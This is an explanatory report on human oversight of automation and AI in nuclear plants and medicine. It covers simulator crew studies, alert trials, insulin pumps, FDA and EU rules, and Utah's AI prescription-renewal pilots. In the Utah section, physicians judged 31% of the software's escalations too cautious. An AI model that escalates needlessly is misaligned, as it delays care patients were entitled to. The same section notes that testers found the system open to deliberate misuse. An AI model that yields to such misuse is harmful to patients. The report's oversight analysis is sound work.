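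Automatic equipment surprised some crews too. In the simple tube accident, four crews opened the steam valves so far that a protection system closed the steam lines. Three of them lost time because they didn't realise at once what had happened.

The failure counts probably overstate the danger at a real plant. Each crew had three people, fewer than would normally respond, and worked with computer screens instead of the panels they knew. Some deadlines were based on trainers' expectations rather than on when harm begins. Every crew eventually found the burst tube. The complex accidents were also designed to be difficult and would be very rare.

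### The same valve with two different indicators

The clearest result comes from near the end of the complex tube accident, when a relief valve stayed slightly open after the crew tried to close it, as a valve had stuck open at Three Mile Island. The control-room indicator correctly showed the valve as open for seven crews but showed it as "closed" for the other seven. Each crew had five minutes to shut a second valve in the same pipe.

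All seven crews with the correct indicator succeeded, and all seven with the false one failed. If the indicator had made no difference, chance alone would have put all seven failures in the misled group about once in 3,400 trials.

The misled crews had other evidence, such as the pressure and level in the tank that collects steam from the valve. But the procedure sent them straight to the next step, and for most of them the reactor pressure was behaving as that step required. Clearer signs of a leak would have appeared only after the five-minute test ended, so crews might have done better in a longer one. Still, the result is a serious problem for any rule that treats the operator as an independent check.

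### How far off were the predictions?

Plants use human reliability analysis to quantify human error in their risk assessments. Thirteen teams of analysts tried to predict the Halden results, using most of the well-known methods.

Their estimates for the same task often differed widely. *Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance* reports that, even without the highest and lowest estimates, they varied by a factor of about 30 to 100 for the tube accident and about 10 for the loss of water. Many teams underestimated the difficulty of the hardest tasks. No method was consistently cautious, so a regulator can't assume that any of them gives a safe upper limit.

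The teams were too pessimistic about recovery. All seven late crews went on to start bleed and feed before the second deadline, although analysts usually assume that a crew that has failed once is more likely to fail again. This assumption can greatly change the estimated overall failure rate. If half of all crews miss the first deadline and half of those also miss the second, 25% fail altogether. If only 5% of the late crews miss the second, the total is 2.5%. Seven recoveries are too few to show which figure is closer, because the true failure rate among late crews could still be as high as about 35%, at the 95% confidence level.

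The study also gave only a rough estimate of the true failure rate for easy tasks. When none of 14 crews failed, the results were compatible with anything from about 1 failure in 10,000 attempts to 13 in 100. The NRC assumed in Generic Issue B-17 that stressed operators fail once in 100 attempts. That rate falls inside this range but is far too optimistic for the complex cases, where at least half the crews missed a deadline.

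Four crews showed a similar pattern in a smaller follow-up on a training simulator at an American plant. In one scenario, the failure of an electrical panel set off many alarms and hid the loss of cooling to the seals of the main coolant pumps. All four crews failed to stop those pumps and start a backup in time. Three of the four also failed to control a burst tube that followed another emergency. All three crews tested on an ordinary burst tube succeeded.

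### Alarm fatigue and the alert that worked too well

Alarm fatigue is the tendency to stop responding to alarms after hearing too many that don't matter. Barbara Drew and colleagues (2014) counted 187 audible alarms per bed per day in the intensive care units of a San Francisco hospital. A nurse looking after two patients would hear one about every four minutes. The researchers checked a large sample of the heart-rhythm alarms and judged nearly nine in ten to be false.

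Prescribing software creates the same problem. Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues (2015) warn in *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* that too many alerts can lead doctors to override the important ones along with the rest. But an override can be correct, because the doctor may have information about the patient that the software lacks. A high override rate can therefore mean tired doctors, poor alerts or both.

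Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested a software alert that was nearly impossible to override. Their randomised trial, published in 2010, involved 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals. The alert appeared when a clinician ordered warfarin, which prevents blood clots, together with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a combination that can cause dangerous bleeding. One group of clinicians got the alert, and the other worked under the hospitals' standard practice.

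The new alert changed behaviour far more than the old arrangement did. Clinicians dropped the order for at least 10 minutes after 111 of 194 alerts in the first group (57%) and 20 of 148 in the second (13.5%). But four patients in the first group had to wait for a drug they needed immediately, two for warfarin and two for the antibiotic. International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* reported that the delays lasted up to three days. The university's review board stopped the trial after six months, though Penn Medicine says none of the four patients was harmed.

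If clinicians in the first group had dropped orders at the second group's rate, they would have dropped about 26 instead of 111. The new alert therefore prevented roughly 85 more risky orders, or about 21 for each delayed treatment. Whether that benefit justified the delays depends on how many of those orders would have caused bleeding, which can't be determined from the main result because it counted what clinicians ordered. The trial does show that a rule that is right for most patients can still need a quick override for the others.

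The Philadelphia trial was also unusual. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review of 69 studies, found that almost all reported better prescribing, and that most of the studies that measured patient outcomes also found benefits. The reviewers noted one other harmful result, a rise in surgical infections after a hospital introduced an alert to shorten antibiotic treatment around heart operations. Both alerts pushed clinicians to give less treatment, possibly less than some patients needed.

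### How often does an insulin pump hand back control?

Early automated insulin pumps returned control to users so often that many people stopped using the automatic mode. *Safety Evaluation of the MiniMed 670G System in Children* followed children aged 7 to 13 who used Medtronic's pump at home for three months. The children left automatic mode an average of 5.8 times a week. Prolonged high glucose was among the main reasons.

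Despite these handovers, no child had severe low blood sugar or diabetic ketoacidosis during the three months. However, the study required a parent or guardian to take part, so the children had more help than some families could provide year after year. The children also spent a median of 81% of the time in automatic mode, compared with 76% for teenagers and 88% for adults in a related study.

According to *Current Diabetes Technology*, even in automatic mode users had to enter the carbohydrates in each meal and prick a finger to calibrate the sensor every 12 hours and whenever the pump prompted them. Someone who has to do all this anyway may not think it worth switching back to automatic mode after yet another exit.

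Outside a closely supervised trial, use of automated insulin delivery fell over time. *Evaluation of real‐life clinical outcomes in Australian youth with type 1 diabetes* reviewed the records of 71 children who had started hybrid closed-loop treatment. They spent 78% of the time in automatic mode after four weeks, 69% after three months and 63% after six months. Ten eventually stopped using it. *The Psychological Implications of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Type 1 Diabetes*, a review, reports that up to a third of users of a first-generation system stopped using the algorithm within three to six months. Their reasons included cost, trouble getting supplies, frustration with the technology and more work than they had expected.

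A later Medtronic system handed back control much less often. In *Safety and Glycemic Outcomes During the MiniMed™ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop System*, teenagers and adults spent more than 94% of the time in automatic mode and left it 1.2 times a week. The two most common causes were users switching automatic mode off and the pump's time-limited fallback mode running out because nobody had calibrated the sensor. About a quarter of the exits came at night, so a typical user would have one roughly every three weeks, probably while asleep.

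The drop from 5.8 exits a week to 1.2 is only a rough comparison, because the participants differed in age and none of these studies randomly assigned people to a pump. It does suggest that designers can do more by making handovers rarer than by training people to handle them. The FDA's human factors tests show whether a user can manage a handover, but they are much less informative about whether the same person will tolerate 300 a year.

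### Wrong advice and fading skill

Someone who supervises an AI system has to recognise its mistakes and may have to work without it. Wrong advice can make clinicians less accurate than they would have been alone. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 American hospital clinicians written cases of patients with breathing failure. The clinicians diagnosed about 73% correctly without help. A reasonably accurate AI model raised this by about 3 percentage points, while a deliberately biased one lowered it by about 11. Showing some clinicians, chosen at random, an image explaining what the model had relied on didn't significantly reduce the loss of accuracy from the biased model. Written cases leave out colleagues, further tests and the chance to go back to the patient, any of which might expose a mistake on a real ward.

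Loss of unaided skill is harder to study because it may take months to appear. The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. AI software can mark suspicious areas on the screen as the camera moves.

In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before the centres introduced AI software and the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that all 19 doctors were experienced. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%). The 95% confidence interval for the drop ran from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

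But the study was observational. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or doctors may have used AI for the patients they thought were most likely to have them. The researchers adjusted for some differences and still found a decline, but they couldn't rule out every other explanation. Three months is also too short to show whether the decline would continue, level off or reverse with practice without the software.

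Randomised trials have tested how well doctors do while the software is running. Another review, *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, concludes that these trials consistently show higher detection, especially of very small growths. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* notes that more recent studies of everyday practice have questioned this benefit. Even if the trials are right, doctors could do better with AI and still get worse at working without it.

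A hospital that expects to use the software nearly all the time may therefore accept some loss of skill. Suppose AI raises detection to 34%, an invented figure, while unaided detection falls from 28.4% to 22.4%. Average detection then rises only if the hospital uses AI in more than about 52% of procedures. Even if the average rises, every patient gets the weaker unaided examination during a long software failure.

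AI might instead teach people what to look for. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors trained with the software to doctors trained conventionally, and reported better quality measures in the later colonoscopies of those who had used the software. The study was a retrospective comparison of only six doctors, so one or two talented trainees could have produced the difference. Still, beginners building a skill could well respond differently from experts who stop using one.

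### When people did better than the automation

In the American simulator study, all four crews shut the reactor down by hand after it lost its feedwater. It would have shut down automatically within about a minute, but the researchers estimated that acting before then gave the crews 45 minutes to start bleed and feed instead of 13, presumably because more water was left in the steam generators. All four crews started it in time, even though a flow reading wrongly suggested that water was reaching the generators.

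The crews had recognised a familiar problem with an obvious first step. Four crews are too few to justify relying on operators to act this early, but their response is a good reason to keep the manual shutdown switch within easy reach.

At the Fukushima Daini plant in Japan, staff did what no automatic system could. The tsunami of March 2011 flooded equipment that three of the plant's four reactors needed to carry heat to the sea. Operators used the pumps that still worked to keep the cores covered with water, while other staff replaced damaged motors and laid about 9 kilometres of heavy temporary cable by hand. All four reactors reached cold shutdown within four days.

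Fukushima Daini still had an outside power line and working control room instruments. At Fukushima Daiichi, about 12 kilometres away, the tsunami left operators with almost no power and, for long periods, few readings they could trust. They improvised too, with car batteries and fire engines, but three reactor cores melted.

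## How do the rules treat AI that advises or decides?

In the United States, software that advises a clinician can fall outside device regulation if the clinician can check the reasons for its advice. This exemption doesn't cover software that decides alone. Utah is trying an arrangement in between, in which doctors review all of an AI system's decisions at first and only a sample later. The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to disregard or stop a high-risk system. Nuclear regulators mostly apply their existing rules to AI.

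### The independent-review test

Congress exempted some clinical software from device regulation in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains. The exemption is in section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Software qualifies only if it meets four criteria:

1. It doesn't acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory diagnostic devices, or patterns from equipment such as heart monitors.
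2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health care professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, or makes recommendations about them.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software.

The fourth criterion concerns the developer's intent, so software doesn't become a device just because a doctor accepts every suggestion without reading it. The developer has to make review possible, but the statute doesn't require anyone to show that doctors do it.

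The FDA worries that automation bias will lead clinicians to skip the review, especially when they are in a hurry. Its 2022 guidance addressed time pressure under the third criterion, which concerns the kind of advice software gives, so software for time-critical decisions failed that criterion. The FDA revised the guidance on 6 January 2026. Health Law Advisor's *Stranger Things* reports that the agency removed time pressure from the reasons for failing the third criterion, and Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that it added time pressure to the fourth. Software for urgent decisions may now fail because the clinician can't review its reasoning. According to National Law Review, the FDA will also consider how much of the task the software automates. Under at least one passage of the revised guidance, software for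 urgent decisions still fails the third criterion, possibly because of an oversight.

The new arrangement is more logical, because urgency affects whether anyone can check the advice, but it probably changes few outcomes. Covington concludes that the FDA's overall approach is the same and that the agency still hasn't explained which decisions count as time-critical.

A bigger change concerns software that offers only one recommendation, which would normally fail the third criterion. ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices* reports that the FDA will now use enforcement discretion if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. This means the FDA will choose not to enforce device rules that still legally apply. The guidance doesn't explain how the FDA will decide that only one option is appropriate. People can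 probably accept a single suggestion with less thought than a list, so the change makes the fourth criterion more important.

Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the FDA issued the revision without asking for public comment. They also note that the revision never specifically mentions AI, although the commissioner presented it as a way to promote AI innovation. The same test therefore applies to a neural network and a simple checklist, even though the checklist is far easier to explain.

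### One product that passes and one that fails

Two hypothetical products show how much depends on time. The first helps a family doctor choose a blood pressure drug at a routine appointment. It reads the patient's diagnoses, recent blood tests and clinic readings, then suggests two drugs. It also shows the guideline and facts it used and warns that a potassium result is missing. The doctor needs 4 minutes to check this, and the treatment could wait for days. This product should meet all four criteria.

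The second product, used in an emergency department, reads the same kinds of record, warns that a patient may have sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) and recommends immediate treatment. Its explanation is just as clear and also takes 4 minutes to check, but the doctor has to decide within 2 minutes. The software would probably fail the fourth criterion, and the FDA would regulate it as a device.

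The FDA sets no limit in minutes, so these numbers only illustrate the reasoning. Like the NRC with reactor operators, the FDA compares the time available with the time required, but it states no margin and has no crew to test.

The sepsis software would fail the first criterion if it also read a continuous heart signal, no matter how much time the doctor had. According to Faegre Drinker (2026), software that relies on continuous or near-continuous measurements generally stays under FDA oversight, while vital signs taken once at a visit don't count as a pattern.

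Developers can satisfy the fourth criterion with a clear display, yet clinicians may still rely on the software too much and miss its mistakes. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, an explanation of what a biased model had relied on didn't significantly help clinicians avoid being misled by it. Faegre Drinker reports that the FDA's 2026 guidance nevertheless puts more emphasis on transparency as a remedy for automation bias.

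### An eye test without an eye doctor

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first device to give a screening decision without a clinician interpreting the image. It looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the blood vessels of the retina that can cause blindness. IDx-DR couldn't have used the exemption, because it analyses medical images and no specialist reviews its result. The FDA instead granted a De Novo request and attached special controls.

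A screening goes as follows:

1. Staff at a primary care clinic take two photographs of each eye.
2. The software checks whether the images are good enough. If they aren't, the staff try again.
3. If it detects more than mild retinopathy, it tells the clinic to refer the patient to an eye-care professional.
4. If it doesn't, it tells the clinic to screen the patient again in 12 months.
5. If the images are still too poor, it gives no result, and the patient needs an ordinary eye examination.

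The FDA also listed people who shouldn't use the test, including patients with persistent vision loss, blurred vision or floaters, and those who have had laser treatment, surgery or injections in the eye. The list includes pregnant patients because retinopathy can progress quickly during pregnancy. A reassuring result could delay care that people in any of these groups need soon.

Michael Abràmoff and colleagues tested the system at ten primary care sites and published the results in 2018. It detected 173 of 198 patients with more than mild retinopathy (87%) and correctly cleared 556 of 621 without it (90%). It couldn't produce a result for about 4% of patients.

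Human review can catch the software's false positives but not its false negatives. Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 patients and 100 have the disease. At the trial's rates, the software would refer 87 of the 100 and miss 13. It would also refer about 94 people who don't have the disease. An eye specialist would examine all 181 referred patients and could correct the 94 mistakes. Nobody would re-examine the 13 missed patients until the next annual test, unless they developed symptoms. Reviewing only the positive results is reasonable mainly because retinopathy usually develops slowly enough for a second screening to help.

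The special controls also reflect how little the user decides. Clinic staff don't judge the retina, so their training is about taking good photographs, and the manufacturer must test whether that training works.

### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah is working with Doctronic, which runs a telehealth service and a medical chatbot, to test AI that renews prescriptions. State law normally reserves that decision for licensed professionals. Their contract is the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "Draft" in its title.

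A 2024 Utah law lets the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy suspend specific state rules for one company's trial if the agency that enforces those rules agrees. For Doctronic's trial, the licensing division promised not to act against the company for unlicensed practice as long as it follows the contract. Utah hasn't licensed the AI itself. According to the Office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, every renewal carries the name of a licensed physician, and patients keep their right to sue.

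A patient first proves their identity and photographs the label of their current medicine. The software compares it with Surescripts, a national network of prescription records. It then asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs and recent changes in health. It may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances. It must pass the case to a physician if:

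- Surescripts shows a more recent prescription, for example with a different dose;
- the case falls outside clinical guidelines or exceeds a set level of complexity;
- the information conflicts;
- the patient may be having a complication from the medicine;
- the patient or the pharmacist asks for a physician.

In one type of failure, when the software can't identify the patient or read the label, it gives the patient an email address for technical support instead of automatically referring them to a physician. A patient about to run out of a heart medicine might then have to realise on their own that they should ask for a doctor.

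Under the original contract, physicians would check each renewal for the first 250 patients before it reached a pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they would check every renewal after it reached the pharmacy. From then on, they would review 5–10% of renewals each month. The Office later changed the first threshold to 250 prescriptions in each group of medicines, so a good record with allergy tablets can't reduce the checks on blood thinners.

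The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected soon after the trial started. In a letter of 20 April, it said it had learned of the agreement only when the system was already live, argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical assessment, and asked the state to suspend the trial immediately. The state refused the next day, replying in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that physicians were still reviewing every renewal. That was a good answer for the first phase, but the trial is meant to test whether the state can relax this review.

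### How often did the physicians agree?

After five months, the software had recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the rest. They considered 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% too cautious.

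For every 1,000 requests, this works out as:

| Software's decision | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Renew (720) | 655 | 65 wanted more information |
| Escalate (280) | 193 | 87 thought it too cautious |

The 65 cases matter most for the next phase because, with review only afterwards, such renewals would reach the pharmacy before a physician could ask for the missing information. Most might be harmless, since wanting a test result doesn't mean the renewal was wrong. An earlier update, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, said that the disagreements reported by then carried at most a minor-to-moderate risk and that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. It also said that outside testers had found that the system might be vulnerable to deliberate misuse.

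The agreement rate could still make the software look better than it is. The physicians judged each case from information that the AI had gathered, so they might not notice if it failed to ask an important question. A stricter test would have a second physician interview some of the patients without seeing the AI's conclusion.

Monthly sampling would be even worse at finding rare mistakes. Suppose the system makes ten harmful renewals in a month. A 5% random sample has about a 60% chance of missing all ten, and a 10% sample has a 35% chance. Sampling can track a common problem over time, but it doesn't help patients whose renewals nobody checks.

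### What the software can't see

Surescripts mainly shows which medicines a patient has received. A full health record would also show kidney tests, blood pressure, new diagnoses and notes from a hospital stay. If a hospital doctor stops a drug, the old prescription may still look active in the pharmacy data. The software then depends on the patient to mention the change.

In the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026), state officials considered making access to health records compulsory. They decided instead that Doctronic should encourage patients to share their records or book a free telehealth appointment, and ask those who decline why. A strict requirement could exclude many of the people the trial was meant to help, since about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider.

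The Office also argued that ordinary prescribing often relies on incomplete information. In Utah, a pharmacist may give an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval, and busy clinics sometimes renew prescriptions with little review. The comparison is partly fair, but the memorandum concedes that a pharmacist usually sees the patient and that a full record matters most in chronic illness.

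Its main argument for the softer rule is less convincing. The Office said that the list of permitted drugs already left out those that need routine laboratory monitoring. Later in the same memorandum, it proposed requiring laboratory results for several drugs still on the list:

| Medicine | Proposed safeguard |
|---|---|
| Flecainide, for irregular heartbeat | Remove it from the list |
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which reduce clotting | Ask about bleeding, interacting drugs and planned procedures, and send any "yes" to a physician; require current laboratory results and regular physician visits |
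| Long-term prednisone, a steroid | Require a physician visit at day 60 and every three months afterwards |
| Chlorthalidone, for high blood pressure | Require a blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a physician visit at day 90 |

These triggers are better than a general instruction to escalate complex cases. An auditor can easily check whether the software escalated every patient who reported unusual bruising, whereas people may disagree about what counts as complex.

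The Office has since removed flecainide, along with butalbital, a headache medicine. It also says it becomes less willing to test a use of AI as the possible harm grows and becomes harder to undo. That policy is closer to an explicit reversibility test than anything in the reactor rules, although it determines which trials the state allows, not how a system must behave during one.

### From renewals to first prescriptions

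On 5 October 2026 Utah announced three more trials, one of which lets Nolla Health's app issue first-time prescriptions for acne creams and gels. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that physicians will check prescriptions for the first 100 patients in advance and for the next 400 afterwards, then at least 10% of prescriptions each month. The possible side effects are mostly redness, dryness and peeling, so a wrong prescription is usually easy to correct. The company met the licensing board before the trial began, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews.

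Nolla's contract sets a clearer standard for reducing physician review than Doctronic's original contract, which listed physician agreement as a benchmark but gave no figure. According to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), Nolla's app must reach at least 95% agreement with the reviewing physicians and never miss a "hard stop", a condition that rules out the drug. Doctronic's 91% would not have met the 95% threshold, although the two tasks are different.

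The rule on hard stops is less strict than it sounds. If only 10 of the first 100 patients have such a condition and the app catches all 10, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The state could learn more by also testing the app on invented patients who all have a hard stop.

State permission doesn't remove federal requirements. Doctronic's software would have trouble qualifying for the FDA's exemption, because it deals directly with patients and, after the first phase, would send renewals before a professional had reviewed them. Nolla's app would probably fail the exemption's first criterion, because it analyses photographs to judge a medical condition. But in January, Becker's Hospital Review, citing Politico, reported that the FDA had taken no position on the Doctronic trial and considered it outside its remit (*AI begins renewing prescriptions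 in Utah*). Doctronic regards its system as part of medical practice, which states regulate. Its executives wouldn't say whether they had sought FDA permission, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026).

As of July, physicians were still reviewing all of Doctronic's renewals, and the company expected to move to automatic ones soon. The contract's first term ran until October 2026, and the Office may grant up to two 12-month extensions.

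### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 takes a different approach from the American exemption. Article 14 covers high-risk AI systems whether they advise or act. Their providers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively, in proportion to the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. As appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to:

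- understand its abilities and limits well enough to monitor it and notice when something is wrong;
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Article 14's requirement for a safe halt suits medical devices better than a requirement for a plain off switch would. A designer could reasonably treat a fallback mode, such as the blood pressure pump's preset rate in the earlier example, as a safe halt.

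The requirement on over-reliance is harder to meet. A provider can warn users about automation bias, but users who are aware of it may still fail to resist it. Article 14 also sets no minimum time for a person to intervene, so a system could have a stop button but leave its user too little time to press it. A careful assessor could object that such oversight isn't "effective".

A separate article requires organisations that use high-risk AI to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This suits a hospital but doesn't apply to someone wearing an insulin pump at home, because the Act's duties for users exclude personal, non-professional use. The manufacturer therefore has to provide nearly all the protection for home devices.

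The Act generally treats medical AI as high-risk if device law requires an independent body to assess it, as it does for most software under Rule 11. The hypothetical blood pressure adviser could therefore be exempt from device rules in the United States but subject to Article 14 in Europe.

These duties don't apply yet. Amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk requirements, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. For AI in products covered by their own EU safety laws, including medical devices, the start date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

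In December 2025, as part of a revision of device law, the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to the section of the AI Act for products that the high-risk requirements don't cover directly. Human oversight requirements for these devices would then come mainly from rules made under device law. Manufacturers would no longer have to follow two overlapping sets of requirements, but the protection would depend on how much of Article 14 the Commission carried over into those rules.

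### AI in nuclear plants

The NRC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan*, published in 2023, describes possible levels of AI and autonomy:

| Level | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Everything |
| 1, insight | Helps with work that doesn't affect plant safety, security or control | Make the decisions |
| 2, collaboration | Makes recommendations that could affect safety, security or control | Check and carry them out |
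| 3, operation | Makes decisions and acts | Supervise |
| 4, fully autonomous | Operates and adapts by itself | Nothing during operation |

The scale helps the NRC plan its work and doesn't permit or forbid anything. Like the older automation scales, it doesn't show how long people have to intervene.

Early commercial uses are mostly in the office. In 2024 Pacific Gas and Electric, which owns the Diablo Canyon plant in California, announced an AI tool that helps staff search technical documents. This fits level 1, since people read the documents and decide what to do. An office tool can still affect safety indirectly, such as when it returns an outdated procedure and nobody checks the date.

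Using AI to control a plant or trip a reactor is much harder to justify. The designer would have to meet the same requirements as for any other safety system, including independence from the control systems and protection against a shared software fault. Engineers can list the conditions in which a simple pressure trip will act, but a neural network may respond unpredictably to a combination of readings that was not in its training data, and accidents produce unusual readings. The NRC was similarly cautious in Part 53, where it refused to accept software alone as protection against human error.

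American, British and Canadian nuclear regulators set out shared principles in September 2024, in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. The paper creates no new requirements, but the regulators advise developers to consider an AI system's autonomy together with the consequences of its failure. They expect that standards written specifically for nuclear AI will be hard to keep current as the technology changes, so they recommend that developers start from existing nuclear standards and general AI standards.

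In Britain, ONR treats AI like any other technology, so a plant's owner must show that it has reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. AI could in principle perform a safety function, but the owner would have to produce convincing evidence that it is reliable. The IAEA has published technical reports on nuclear uses of AI, but they don't bind its members.

For now, a design that keeps AI out of the protection system is probably the easiest to defend. An AI controller could adjust the plant's output while a conventional system remains able to shut the reactor down. If the controller made a bad decision, protection wouldn't depend on an operator understanding why.

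### Can review replace the power to stop?

Letting a person review the machine's reasoning can replace a stop control only if nothing happens until that person acts. The blood pressure adviser needs no separate stop button because the software cannot treat the patient, and a doctor who is unsure can decline to write the prescription.

This protection disappears when the software acts first. Suppose Doctronic's system wrongly renews a 90-day prescription and a physician discovers the mistake a week later. The physician can tell the patient to stop, which prevents up to 83 days of unnecessary treatment but not the first 7. That may be enough for an acne cream. But a drug that can disturb the heart's rhythm could cause harm in the first week, so a physician would have to review the renewal before the patient took any tablets.

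Reviewing reasons after the event can still help later patients, because investigators can find out why a system made a mistake and the developer can correct it.

People with the power to stop a system also need good information. The operators at Three Mile Island cut back the emergency cooling because they misunderstood the water level. If an AI system had recommended keeping the pumps running, an explanation based on the subcooling margin might have helped them, but one based on the pressuriser level would have made things worse.

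The second phase of Utah's trial gives a physician the power to read the patient's answers and a pharmacist the power to stop a renewal. The physician can read the answers only after the prescription has gone out. The pharmacist can hold back the renewal before the patient takes the medication, but the contract doesn't require Doctronic to send the pharmacist the answers.

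## How are the requirements enforced?

The NRC enforces its requirements for human control mainly through licences. A company needs a licence to run a reactor, its operators need their own, and at least two NRC inspectors work at every operating plant. The FDA reviews most higher-risk devices before sale, then depends largely on manufacturers and hospitals to report harm. Both agencies let a company judge first whether a later change needs permission, and companies sometimes judge wrongly.

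### Licence conditions, operators and inspectors

A reactor's technical specifications list the safety equipment that must work while the reactor is running, how often the owner must test it, and how long the reactor may run without it. If one channel of a protection system fails, for instance, the owner might have a few hours to repair it or put it into trip. If the owner can do neither in time, the reactor typically has to be shut down. Running it past the deadline violates the licence even if no accident follows.

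Operators with individual licences must pass an operating test every year and a written examination in each requalification cycle, which can last no more than two years. In March 1997 the NRC cited the Salem plant for breaching both the annual test requirement and the two-year limit. It described the training as high quality and blamed the breaches on weak planning.

Inspectors also check whether operators can do what the safety analysis assumes. They can watch a crew on the simulator, walk the route to a valve and compare the times with those in the analysis. These checks depend on an accurate simulator. After an automatic shutdown at River Bend in Louisiana in December 2014, the NRC found that operators had practised on a simulator that didn't correctly reproduce the behaviour of the plant's feedwater system after a shutdown. In 2015 the NRC rated the finding "white", meaning low to moderate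 safety significance.

### When does replacing a machine with a person need approval?

An owner can change many of a plant's procedures without asking the NRC. Section 50.59 of Title 10 sets the limit. As printed in eCFR's *§ 50.59 Changes, tests, and experiments*, it covers procedures described in the plant's safety analysis report, including "assumed operator actions and response times". The owner needs a licence amendment if a change to the technical specifications is necessary, or if the change would do any of these:

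- make an accident, or a malfunction of important equipment, more than minimally likelier;
- make the consequences of either more than minimally worse;
- create the possibility of a new type of accident, or of a malfunction with a different result;
- exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material, or depart from the method of analysis behind the plant's safety case.

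Replacing an automatic action with a manual one could easily fail the first of these tests. Under the failure rates that NRC staff assumed for Generic Issue B-17, the change would make the action 100 times as likely to fail just after an accident begins.

The plant's owner does its own evaluation of a change, keeps a written record and sends the NRC a brief summary at least every 24 months. If nobody at the plant realises that a change needs approval, the NRC might not learn of it for two years unless an inspector asks.

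When the owner does apply, the reviewers look at how the change affects people. NRC's *Human Factors Engineering* (2016), chapter 18 of the Standard Review Plan, lists replacing automatic actions with manual ones as an example of a change that can require a human factors review. The rule on amendments, eCFR's *§ 50.92 Issuance of amendment*, contains one of the few mentions of reversibility in US reactor regulation. It requires the NRC to be "particularly sensitive" to requests with irreversible consequences. Its example is a significant increase in the plant's releases, so the provision would rarely affect a manual action.

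### Prairie Island and Salem

The NRC's *Information Notice No. 97-78* (October 1997) warned nuclear plant owners that more of them were relying on operators in place of automatic equipment, often without considering whether the operators could do the work. The notice created no new requirements, but it described two plants that had broken existing ones.

The first was Prairie Island, a two-reactor plant in Minnesota owned by Northern States Power. After an earthquake, its safety pumps would draw river water through an emergency intake line. The safety analysis assumed that this line could supply at least 18,000 gallons a minute without operator action, even at the lowest river level. According to NRC's *EA-96-402* (1997), a test on 15 November 1995 gave about 17,500 gallons a minute at normal river levels, which meant only 11,600 at low levels.

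This result started a deadline under the technical specifications. The company ended it by approving a new safety evaluation that relied on operators to make up for a weak pipe by cutting off cooling water to nonessential equipment. To give them time, the evaluation assumed that an intake canal would keep supplying water for at least an hour after an earthquake, although nobody had shown that the canal could withstand one.

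NRC inspectors questioned the evaluation in December 1995, and in October 1996 the agency concluded that the company should have asked for approval. Operators might cut off the wrong equipment or fail to act, and the plant's safety analysis had never considered what either mistake would do. On 23 January 1997 the NRC proposed a $50,000 penalty for a Severity Level III violation, on a scale where level I is the most serious. It gave the company no credit for corrective action because the company hadn't dealt with a concern that gates between the canal and the safety pumps might not stay open in an earthquake.

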